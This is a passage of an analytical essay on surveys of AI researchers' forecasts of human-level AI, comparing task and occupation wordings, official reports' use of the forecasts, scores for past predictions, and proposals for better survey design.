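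The Government Office for Science also asked experts directly, and its annex makes their disagreement about the date clear. It reports their estimates as "2025 to 2070 to never", notes that the experts weren't a representative sample, and points out that many of the people predicting AGI soon had a commercial interest in it.

Even so, the annex's range is too narrow. Its ends match the 2040 date from Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2068 date that Gruetzemacher and colleagues obtained for 99% of human tasks. The annex lists both surveys in its notes, along with the 2016 ESPAI, whose occupation question gave a 50% date in the late 2130s. Including that answer would have extended the range by about seventy years. The Government Office for Science may have left it out because "full automation of labor" doesn't sound like "human level AI". But if the two milestones are nearly the same, the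 annex omits the largest disagreement among its sources.

ITU summarizes the 2023 survey in a single sentence that leaves out most of the uncertainty. It reports that the "nearly 3,000" researchers gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2047, but "only a 25% chance" that it would arrive by the early 2030s. ITU does better than many news stories by including both probabilities. But it presents the results as a single shared view, omitting the date from the occupation question and giving no sign that respondents' answers differed widely. It also overstates the sample size for this forecast, which used answers to the task question from only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents.

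The word "only" makes the number sound low. A 25% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within a decade would alarm many officials. It seems low in the ITU report because it follows two predictions from people at Google.

### Reviews, lists and language models

ITU's footnote cites a review of expert forecasts by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, instead of the survey itself. ITU also writes that the review "echoed" the survey's result. Todd may well have taken the figure from ESPAI, and if he did, his review repeats the result without confirming it. An official who sees the same date in both could easily count one piece of evidence twice.

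The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps an online list of resources called *AI Risk & Accountability*. One entry, apparently for ESPAI, describes a survey about when "high level machine learning" will arrive, but the survey asked about high-level machine *intelligence*. Researchers have used machine learning for decades, so the entry could confuse readers about what the survey asked experts to predict.

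The RAND team went to the journal article itself, but used a newer kind of intermediary, language models, to write about it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting. The human researchers gave directions, corrected the drafts and checked the facts, and at the end each co-author separately reviewed every reference. They list the mistakes they often had to correct, including treating distinct concepts as the same.

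The claim that the occupation question requires deployment is that sort of mistake, and it passed every check. A person could have made it just as easily, and the published text doesn't show who did. Checking that a reference exists and contains the right year wouldn't catch it, because both 2047 and 2116 are correct. Someone would have to read the question that the respondents answered.

In other respects, the RAND text is more informative than the official documents. It gives the 69-year gap and warns that framing effects, which few policymakers are likely to have read about elsewhere, can move an estimate by "ten to 15 years" even when the definition stays the same. That is close to the 17-year gap that Grace and colleagues found between the two answer formats.

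### What sets the planning horizon

None of these documents uses 2047 or 2116 as a deadline. Governments and international bodies planning for AI tend to choose a nearby year and describe several possible outcomes. The British annex has five scenarios for 2030. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* based them on evidence and consultations with more than 70 experts. It left out any largely harmless future because the purpose was to test policies against difficult ones.

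The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They range from capabilities staying about where they were in 2025, the option that Bouchard found missing from LEAP's question, to AI systems matching people at remote work. Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible and report "little expert consensus" on which is most likely, so the scenarios come without probabilities. They argue that governments should plan for several scenarios, to avoid both underestimating AI and overreacting to advances that might have little practical use.

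Earlier reports in the series took the same approach. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described experts as split over whether progress would slow down, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the future of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain".

Bengio and colleagues use LEAP for narrower predictions. They report that experts saw a 50% chance of AI scoring 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. They could not quote a LEAP date for AGI because the panel first gave one a few months after their report came out. They also write that experts expect "limited" deployment of self-driving vehicles in 2030, but they don't give a number. This keeps the distinction between feasibility and adoption that the RAND text loses, but two officials could read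 "limited" very differently.

Forecasts of specific test scores are easier to check than a date for human-level AI, but they can become outdated quickly. The panel answered in 2025, and by spring 2026 the same experts expected AI to affect society more than they had predicted the year before, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Some public bodies also collect their own evidence. The OECD (2024) describes a meeting where an official reported on a forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind that aimed to give policymakers probabilities for possible AI developments. The British government's AI Security Institute relies on tests instead. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses results from more than 30 advanced systems to argue that AGI is plausible "in the coming years". Test results show what AI can do now, but predicting a date from them also requires an assumption about the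 pace of progress.

A citation does not show that a forecast influenced a decision. The UK government's press release for the British discussion paper, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, announced that the paper would inform the talks at the AI Safety Summit the following week. That doesn't show whether anyone at the summit mentioned the surveys or changed their mind because of them. Both British papers also state that they don't represent government policy. Better evidence would be minutes in which officials discuss the forecast, or a deadline that they moved after seeing it. The RAND team thinks that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a probability alone doesn't show what difference their own choices would make.

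### One policy with two deadlines

Suppose an employment ministry wants a new system of income support to be ready by the time machines can do all human work. It needs 15 years to design the system, pass the law and build up a fund, so it must start at least 15 years before the forecast date.

| Forecast from the 2023 ESPAI | Date | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2027 | 2012 |
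| All occupations, 10% chance | 2037 | 2022 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2047 | 2032 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2116 | 2101 |

If the system takes 15 years to prepare, an official who has read only "all occupations by 2116" can wait until 2101 to start. A colleague who has read "all tasks by 2047, with 10% by 2027" has to start by 2032, and should have started in 2012 if she wants to be ready for the 10% chance of 2027. The officials would also disagree about whether today's workers need the system, because someone who starts work at 22 in 2026 will be 43 in 2047 but would be 112 in 2116.

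The two officials would have disagreed much less if both had read the 10% dates. Either way, the latest start has already passed. Whether they should plan for the 10% date or the 50% date depends on what is at stake. Let C be the cost of setting up the system, L the loss from not having it when people need it, and p the chance that they will. Setting it up is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

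If the loss from being unprepared would be ten times the cost of preparing, the ministry should be ready by the time the chance reaches 10%, which is 2027 or 2037 depending on whether the question asked about tasks or occupations. If the loss would be only twice the cost, the ministry can wait until the chance reaches 50%, but the same difference in wording moves that date by 69 years.

Putting the probabilities into words could hide the fact that even a small chance of a large loss can justify preparing. The UK government annex includes a standard scale from British intelligence assessment, on which a 10–20% chance is "highly unlikely" and a 40–50% chance is "a realistic possibility". An official who hears that machines are "highly unlikely" to be able to do every task by 2027 will probably conclude that preparations can wait, even if the potential loss is ten times the cost of preparing.

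Many people could need support long before machines can do every job, so neither headline date is a good deadline for this policy. Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines could drive trucks by about 2035. These dates are for when machines could do the work, not when they would be widely used, so the ministry might have a little longer. Bengio and colleagues report that healthcare AI that matches human diagnosticians in research often needs another three to five years of approval, training and integration before hospitals use it widely. They also report that programmers took up coding assistants within one to four years of their release.

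*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that governments can avoid choosing a date by adjusting workforce policy in response to changes they observe, such as workers losing their jobs to AI. This would suit a retraining grant that a ministry can introduce within a year. But a system that takes 15 years to build would arrive long after the first drivers needed it, so the ministry still has to rely on a forecast for slow policies.

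## Has any wording predicted events better?

Neither the question that produced the 2047 forecast nor the one that produced 2116 has a track record yet, because machines still can't do every task or every occupation. But the 2023 ESPAI also asked about 39 narrower tasks, and AI has already managed some that researchers had placed decades away.

### Why the two main questions have no score

Both 50% dates are far off, but the early part of each curve will soon face a test. Researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would master all tasks by 2027. If 2027 ends without such machines, the squared-error penalty will be

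0.10² = 0.01,

which is tiny. The penalty for the occupation forecast will be smaller still, because that curve doesn't reach 10% until 2037. The occupation forecast will keep the better score in every year until the milestone arrives, simply because it is the lower of the two. If machines then master everything in 2035, the task forecast will be better from that year on. Scores from the waiting period therefore tell us very little about which question was the better guide.

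There is also no agreed way to tell when either milestone has arrived. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption, so someone would have to judge whether machines could do every kind of task, possibly without seeing them do it. If Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 forecast is right, arguments about this could begin within about a year.

### Narrow tasks that AI has already done

ESPAI's narrow tasks are easier to check, because one public success shows that a task is feasible. The table lists seven of the forecasts Grace and colleagues published from the 2023 survey.

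| Task | 50% chance by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Done in September 2026 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Done by September 2026 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2042 | Unclear |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Apparently not done |
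| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 2035 | Unclear |
| Build a payment processing site from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Unclear |
| Download and fine-tune a large language model | 2028 or earlier | Probably done by the end of 2025 |

The two mathematics forecasts were far too late. In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. A milestone that researchers in October 2023 had put 27 years away took just under three. The wait was even shorter by the survey's definition, because the task was feasible some time before a lab finished it.

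A top journal would surely publish a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, so the same results meet the milestone on theorems. A strict judge might also want AI to choose its own theorems, since people posed these problems. But the change is large enough to affect careers. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), about 70% of the graduate students and postdocs surveyed said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months.

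There is less evidence on the other tasks. The research group Epoch AI reports that by the end of 2025 an AI had outscored human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems, though the score covers only five of them. One of the seven is fine-tuning the older model GPT-2, which means giving it further training for a particular purpose. AI speeds up research inside at least one lab, but the milestone on papers requires it to carry out a study and write it up by itself. There seems to be no published assessment of whether AI can do that or build the payment site.

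The mathematics results alone don't show that researchers were too pessimistic about everything. Three years after a survey, events can show that a long-range forecast was too late, but not that it was too early. If researchers expected a task to take 17 years, AI might do it in three, but nobody can find out before 2040 that 17 years was too short. Scoring long forecasts this early therefore tends to make them look too cautious. A lack of news about a task also doesn't settle whether AI could do it, because a lab that could build a robot electrician might prefer to build warehouse robots.

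An earlier check, done longer after the forecasts were made, was more favorable to the researchers. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay, compared the 32 narrow milestones in the 2016 survey with what had happened since and rated the forecasts "just right" overall.

### Four forecasts for the same kind of problem

AI researchers' forecasts for mathematics were no more accurate a year after the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the 2024 survey. According to Todd, the researchers' median estimate in December 2024 was that AI would not solve a Millennium-type problem until about 2054, but AI solved one 21 months later. The 2024 estimate was four years later than the 2023 forecast, though the two dates may come from different ways of combining answers.

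Other forecasters had answered differently worded questions about the same kind of problem. Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's experts one, and the forecasting site Metaculus has had another open since October 2024 (its rules are in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, 2024).

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | A leading lab could build a system that solves such a problem | 50% by 2050 |
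| ESPAI, 2024 | AI solves such a problem | Median about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially helps to | 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | 50% by December 2035 |

The strictest wording produced the earliest predicted date. Only 17 people had answered on Metaculus, so this may be chance, but it is a reason not to attribute every gap between surveys to wording, since who answers, and when, can matter more.

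The Metaculus rule also shows a drawback of precise wording. A journal can take years to review and print a long proof, so the question may stay open well after AI has solved the problem. A forecaster who correctly predicted when AI would solve it could still lose points for misjudging how long publication would take.

### Does either answer format come nearer?

No one seems to have published scores that separate respondents who gave years from those who gave probabilities. AI Impacts has put the anonymised answers online, with around 250 estimates for each narrow task, so anyone could make the comparison.

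For the mathematics milestones, the result is fairly predictable. People who write years usually give earlier dates, so whenever AI reaches a milestone before either group expected, their forecast will be the nearer one. The two formats gave 17 and 34 years for all tasks. The midpoint is

(17 + 34) / 2 = 25.5 years.

The forecast with the earlier date will have the smaller error if machines master all tasks before the midpoint between the two dates, and the other will if they take longer. A single outcome can only show which side of the midpoint it fell on.

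Even the better format can be badly wrong. ESPAI's forecast of 27 years for solving a long-standing mathematics problem combines answers from both formats. If the formats differed by a factor of two here as well, with 27 in the middle, the forecast would have been about 19 years from people who wrote years and about 38 from people who wrote probabilities. The real wait was about three years, so those forecasts would have been about 16 and 35 years too long.

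Scoring more milestones would add less evidence than their number suggests, because they aren't independent tests. If a new training method speeds up AI in general, it could bring thirty milestones forward at once. The question format that produced earlier dates would then look better on all thirty because of a single unexpected advance.

If ESPAI had opened with a leading statement such as "AI is improving at an astonishing rate", respondents would probably have given earlier dates, and in mathematics those would also have been closer to the truth. But a leading statement isn't a good way to find out what researchers believe, and this one would have made the forecasts worse if progress had stalled in 2024.

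Forecasts of early dates have sometimes been too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own scenario of very fast progress. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the figure to roughly 75% after more data came in. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a research funder, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as growth in computing power.

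### The AI Digest survey

Forecasts with a short deadline and a concrete rule avoid many of these problems. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict what a set of published numbers would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later analysed the answers of all 421 forecasters.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
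| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

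These forecasters were mostly junior people in AI with a strong interest in its risks, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The survey defined it in nearly the same words as ESPAI, whose 2023 edition produced a date of 2047. The later survey date and the method of averaging may explain some of the 17-year difference, but most of it probably comes from differences between the two groups of forecasters.

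This group was unusually bullish, but it still underestimated Cybench scores and revenue. It overestimated SWE-Bench Verified scores and public concern, and was almost exactly right on FrontierMath. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so we can't use accuracy over one year to decide whose long-range date to trust.

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because of timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this was already above the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. Later respondents gave much higher numbers to the same question.

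The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas during 2025. The median chances were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Treating the medians as one person's forecasts, the average squared penalty is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26.

Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25, slightly better. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by. A fourth, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category.

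Concrete rules can also bring in irrelevant considerations. Some people gave low forecasts for Cybench because they thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. They were partly predicting what companies would publish, which presumably interested the researchers much less than what AI could do.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd covers a longer period, from early 2025 to October 2026, and several kinds of forecaster. He took part in LEAP, so some of the forecasts are his own.

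| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

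Todd had expected faster progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel did, but AI still improved much faster than he predicted. Within months of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI had also passed both FrontierMath scores that LEAP's experts had forecast for 2027 and 2030, as quoted in the report.

Newer forecasts went out of date even faster. In LEAP's April 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours. According to Todd, AI reached three hours that month.

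Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders expected in six months generally took six to eighteen. The finding that experts did better than superforecasters is fairly solid where both groups answered the same LEAP questions. The finding about company leaders is weaker because they chose their own words and topics in interviews and essays, with no rule for deciding whether they were right. They also have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate in a period of fast progress.

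Most of Todd's measures are benchmark scores and revenue, which grew unusually fast. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now.

### Wrong about AI or wrong about the experts

A published forecast can miss for three reasons. A journalist may misreport the answer, the question may distort what the respondent believes, or the respondent may be wrong about AI. The total error is the sum:

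published date − actual date = (published date − answer) + (answer − belief) + (belief − actual date).

The parts can cancel out. Suppose a researcher believes that a milestone will arrive in 2050, but the wording leads her to write 2040, and it arrives in 2030. If the press reports her answer correctly, the error is

0 + (2040 − 2050) + (2050 − 2030) = −10 + 20 = 10 years.

A neutral question would have recorded her belief exactly and produced an error of 20 years. The distorting question scored better because its bias happened to offset her mistake. If the milestone had arrived in 2070 instead, the neutral question would have been off by 20 years and the distorting one by 30.

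Suppose a newspaper had reported in 2024 that AI researchers saw even odds of AI solving a long-standing mathematics problem by 2050. The report would have been correct, but its readers would have been badly unprepared for AI solving one in 2026. If a careless editor had changed 2050 to 2026, the article would have predicted the event but misrepresented the researchers. The later event would not change the fact that the reporter copied the number correctly and the editor introduced an error.

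Analysts can sometimes estimate how much of a forecasting error comes from the question. The AI Digest survey gave the three companies' annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure was several months old. The real total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so Epoch AI calculates that a correct starting point would have raised the forecast from $16 billion to at most $19.2 billion. The result was $30.4 billion. The outdated figure explains about $3 billion of the $14 billion miss, and the rest comes mainly from growth that almost nobody expected.

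Todd gives similar reasons for his own misses. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as comparable to one from 10% to 12%, but on the trend he was following, it was comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%. Better wording would have made these mistaken expectations clearer, but it wouldn't have corrected them.

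For the long-standing mathematics problem, researchers expected a wait about nine times as long as the real one. That error is larger than any known effect of wording. Changing the answer format doubled the expected wait for all tasks, and asking about occupations instead of tasks roughly quadrupled it. The mathematics problem is an extreme case, though. Over a single year, the AI Digest forecasters came within a percentage point on FrontierMath. Nobody knows yet whether the error in the date for all tasks will be more like the first case or the second, but the answers to the task and occupation questions already differ by 69 years.

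## How can surveys be designed so that wording matters less?

Better wording can help AI researchers report what they actually believe, though it can't make them better forecasters. The right remedy depends on the problem, because some respondents misread a question, others read it correctly but have unusual examples in mind, and others form their opinions while answering.

### Checking what respondents understood

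According to AI Impacts, people who test ESPAI's questions take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means and how they are working out an answer. Such tests reveal misreadings that nobody could spot from the numerical answers alone. The suspicion that some respondents predict adoption instead of feasibility came partly from this kind of testing.

A handful of testers can easily miss a problem. If one respondent in five misreads a question and the team tries it on ten people, the chance that all ten read it correctly is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If only one in twenty misreads it, the chance is about 60%. Talking to testers also doesn't show how common a misreading is.

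Precise definitions don't solve the problem either. In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether automating AI research would triple the pace of progress. They defined tripling as "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, growing as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Judging by their written reasons, some participants still seemed to have understood the idea differently. Experts generally assumed that such an acceleration would mean AGI, while superforecasters disagreed among themselves about that. As titotal notes, LEAP's team left a question on students' use of AI out of its analysis because of "substantial misinterpretation".

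Reading everyone's reasons is practical for 18 people but slow for 2,778. Karger and colleagues used a language model to pick out the main reasons in their 2026 survey on AI's economic effects, then checked the results by hand. A cheaper option, which ESPAI doesn't seem to have tried, is a comprehension question straight after the forecast:

> Suppose a machine could do a pharmacist's job better and more cheaply than any pharmacist, but no pharmacy used one. Would the job count as automatable in the question you have just answered? (Yes / No / Not sure)

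After people give their forecasts, a survey team could check how they read the forecast question by asking a follow-up question whose right answer is yes. The team could then compare the forecasts of people who answered correctly with everyone else's. Because the follow-up comes after the forecast, it can't influence it, but some people will work out the correct reading only when they see the follow-up, so the survey will undercount misreadings.

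### Separate questions about feasibility and adoption

ESPAI's instruction to consider feasibility leaves people who have strong views about adoption with nowhere to express them. Comerford and Soll (2025) propose that when people face a question about a trend, they often answer a simpler one, such as whether things are good or bad now. In the same way, a researcher who reads "full automation of labor" might estimate when most people will be out of work. A pair of questions would give each thought its own place:

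> a. In what year will there first be a 50% chance that machines *could* drive half of all truck miles in the United States, as safely as human drivers and for less money?
>
> b. In what year will there first be a 50% chance that machines *do* drive half of those miles?

Both items use the same share of miles, so the difference between the answers is the delay the respondent expects between feasibility and adoption. If (a) required machines to handle every route and (b) required them to drive only half of the miles, a respondent could reasonably expect adoption to come first.

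Karger and colleagues separated what AI can do from how widely it is used. They told respondents that the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios described AI's capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use. They then asked about economic outcomes, including the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. Unlike a single question about automation, this design let them distinguish beliefs about the effects of very capable AI from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. They traced the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy mainly to different beliefs about the effects.

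Their survey doesn't show that a second item changes the dates people give for feasibility, and no one seems to have tested this. Asking two similar questions in a row might even create a new distortion, by suggesting to respondents that their answers should differ. Giving a random half of respondents only (a) would show whether that happens.

### The same introduction and a random order

Only ESPAI's task question tells people to assume that science continues undisturbed. The obvious fix is to give both questions this assumption or neither. With the assumption, respondents needn't think about wars and bans, but their answers only forecast what happens if no such disruption occurs. A survey could keep the assumption and add a question about how likely a long disruption is, so that readers worried about a ban on AI research could adjust the date. Either change would make the results somewhat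 harder to compare with earlier editions.

Question order needs a different treatment, because some question has to come first. A random half of the occupation group could date the four jobs before being asked about full automation, and the other half afterwards. Randomizing the order lets researchers measure how earlier questions influence later answers and keeps a single order from affecting the whole sample, though it doesn't remove the influence. It takes no extra time from respondents, but fewer of them see each order.

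### Asking one person for both dates

No ESPAI respondent dates both all tasks and all occupations, so no one has ever had to explain a 69-year gap. A survey could ask one question near the beginning and the other at the end, then draw both of the person's curves on one graph with a neutral note:

> You gave a later date for every occupation than for every task. Some people intend this and others don't. You can change either answer, or keep both and tell us why they differ.

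This is a new proposal for ESPAI, but Karger and colleagues have already tried something similar. Their respondents forecast economic outcomes first without assuming any AI scenario, then under each of the three scenarios. The team ran seven checks on the median forecasts.

| Check | The team flagged a forecast if |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | The general forecast was far from the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by how likely the respondent thought each scenario |
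| Range | The general forecast was lower or higher than all three scenario forecasts |
| Order | The moderate forecast did not lie between the slow and rapid ones |
| Direction | Faster AI progress pushed the outcome the opposite way from what more than 85% of respondents expected |
| Timeline | AI progress pushed the outcome one way in 2030 and the other way in 2050 |
| Size | The number was implausible, such as annual growth above 30% |
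| Jobs | Unemployment and the shares of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs added up to more than 100% |

Only the range check led the team to remove answers, because only that one caught a clear contradiction. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% or 5%, depending on the scenario, can't also expect 1.5% overall when one of the scenarios has to be the best match. An unusual direction or order may just be an unusual opinion. (The weighted-average check is oddly lenient. As printed, it requires a gap more than five times the size of the general forecast, so a forecast that 62% of adults will be in the labor force could never fail it. This may be a misprint.)

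The team emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers it had flagged and invited them to review those answers. It told them they could keep any that reflected their real beliefs, and offered $50 to those who spent a substantial amount of time on the review. It didn't contact members of the public. The table shows how many people then dropped out of the charts for economic growth and labor force participation, and how the median forecasts for the rapid scenario changed.

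| Group | People at first | Removed, growth | Removed, participation | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 5 (7%) | 9 (13%) | 3.5%, unchanged | 55.5% to 55.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 5 (10%) | 5 (10%) | 5.4% to 5.3% | 55.0% to 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 3 (8%) | 4 (11%) | 4.5% to 4.0% | 53.5% to 54.6% |
| Public | 401 | 140 (35%) | 175 (44%) | 5.0% to 4.5% | 57.0% to 57.7% |

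The charts exclude anyone missing even one forecast for that outcome, so these are counts of people, not answers. Far more members of the public failed than members of the other groups, but the invitation to revise may not explain the difference, because the other groups also had more experience with such numbers.

Excluding respondents who gave inconsistent answers hardly changed the medians, even for the public sample, which lost more than a third of its members, so the inconsistent answers evidently didn't lean strongly in one direction. A consistency check on ESPAI's dates could have a larger effect, because the possible inconsistency there does lean one way. In every edition, the dates for occupations were later than those for tasks.

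One objection is that such a check forces people to be consistent. A researcher who sees two curves far apart may move one towards the other because the gap looks like a mistake, and the survey itself would then have created the agreement in its results. The team should therefore publish the original answers next to the revised ones, and should keep the answers of people who leave the gap in place, since it is debatable whether the two milestones coincide. It should also report which curve people moved, because 2047 would look more like their considered view if most of them brought occupations forward, and 2116 would if most pushed tasks back.

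### Letting respondents see their own curve

ESPAI could let respondents build the whole curve instead of typing three numbers. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) cites experiments by Goldstein and Rothschild in which people laid out an entire distribution on a graphical display. Statistics calculated from these displays were more accurate than the ones people gave when asked directly. The participants were online crowdworkers, not experts making forecasts for the middle of the century.

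One such display has "balls and bins", where each ball stands for a share of the probability and each bin for a range of values. *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* (2019) describes it as a way to get people to consider their whole distribution at once. With 20 balls worth 5% each, the invented researcher who gave 5, 20 and 60 years would fill the bins like this:

| Years from now | Balls | Probability |
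|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 2 | 10% |
| 5–20 | 8 | 40% |
| 20–60 | 8 | 40% |
| Later, or never | 2 | 10% |

The last bin gives sceptics a place for "never", and respondents can't give a cumulative probability that falls over time. But 20 balls can't express a 1% chance, and the survey's designers still have to choose the bins. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, a study in which people predicted the results of economic trials, found that changing the form mostly had little effect on forecasts, but people whose sliders covered a wider range gave higher ones. A chart that runs to 2200 might similarly produce later dates than one that stops at 2075, so a survey should randomly vary the chart's end date.

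There is no good reason yet to keep one of ESPAI's current formats and drop the other. Zhang and colleagues called for research into which is more accurate, and results from other fields conflict. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes one study in which experts did much better when they chose the dividing points themselves than when they assigned probabilities to fixed intervals. A comparison with 345 historical data points found the reverse. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) mentions a further option, letting the expert supply both the value and the probability, so that a researcher who already thinks "one chance in three by 2035" could write that.

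Feedback is easier to add than a new display, and the same review reports that instant visual feedback has helped experts. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) gives a small worked example in which a translator estimated how long he takes to translate a page into Arabic. The facilitator showed him the fitted curve and had him consider the fifth-fastest and fifth-slowest of 100 pages. He kept changing his numbers until the curve matched his beliefs. Such feedback can bring the curve closer to an expert's beliefs, but it can't make those beliefs more accurate. The translator could also draw on his own experience, whereas no AI researcher has ever seen all labor become automatable.

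For ESPAI, the most useful feedback might be to translate each person's answers into the other format. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI forecasts. The researcher who wrote 5, 20 and 60 years would see:

> Your answers mean roughly a 24% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 years and 80% within 40 years. Please change anything that looks wrong.

If people in both formats revised their answers until both versions of their answers looked right to them, the 17-year gap between the formats should shrink. If the gap stayed the same, the explanation that people don't notice what their answers imply would look much weaker.

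### A direct question with a scoreable one

LEAP's question about three scenarios had respondents predict a panel's votes, which made their answers scoreable but hid what they expected to happen. In place of that single question, titotal suggests these, here in shortened form:

> A. How likely is slow, moderate or rapid progress?
>
> B. How likely is each of these to be the panel's most common choice?
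>
> C. If progress really is rapid, what share of the panel will say so? (The same for slow and moderate.)

A records the belief, and B can be scored against the panel's vote. C is harder to score than titotal suggests, because someone first has to decide whether progress was rapid, which is the dispute the panel was meant to settle. If B or C has to be dropped to save time, which titotal would accept, C is the better one to drop.

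*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues for keeping ordinary accuracy scores and adding scores for how well forecasters predict one another's judgments on subjects that nobody can score objectively. That is a reason to ask forecasters what others will say, but it doesn't show that their own forecasts become more accurate when this question follows. If only the predictions about others earn a reward, people may even put less effort into their own forecasts.

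A concrete definition leaves the panel less to argue about. Karger and colleagues' 2026 survey includes a question on whether the median member of an expert panel will agree, at the end of 2030, that a household robot on the market can do at least four of five named chores. The robot must succeed in more than 99% of attempts and do the chores as well as the median human. It would take one more line to add the question "And how likely do *you* think it is that such a robot will exist?"

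### Groups that discuss the question

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, often over several rounds. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version with a discussion in the middle. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how a team used it to estimate risks from AI:

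1. Each expert reads the background material, makes a first estimate alone and writes down the reasons.
2. The team combines the estimates using medians and looks for large disagreements.
3. The experts discuss those disagreements.
4. Each expert receives a summary of the discussion and makes a second estimate.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, goes further, with a facilitator who helps a small group agree on a single distribution.

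These methods suit the task and occupation questions well, because a discussion can quickly reveal that two people mean different things by "task". An ordinary survey would record both answers without revealing the difference. However, the group may converge because one member is persuasive. If researchers keep the first estimates, they can see how far people moved, but not whether they moved for good reasons.

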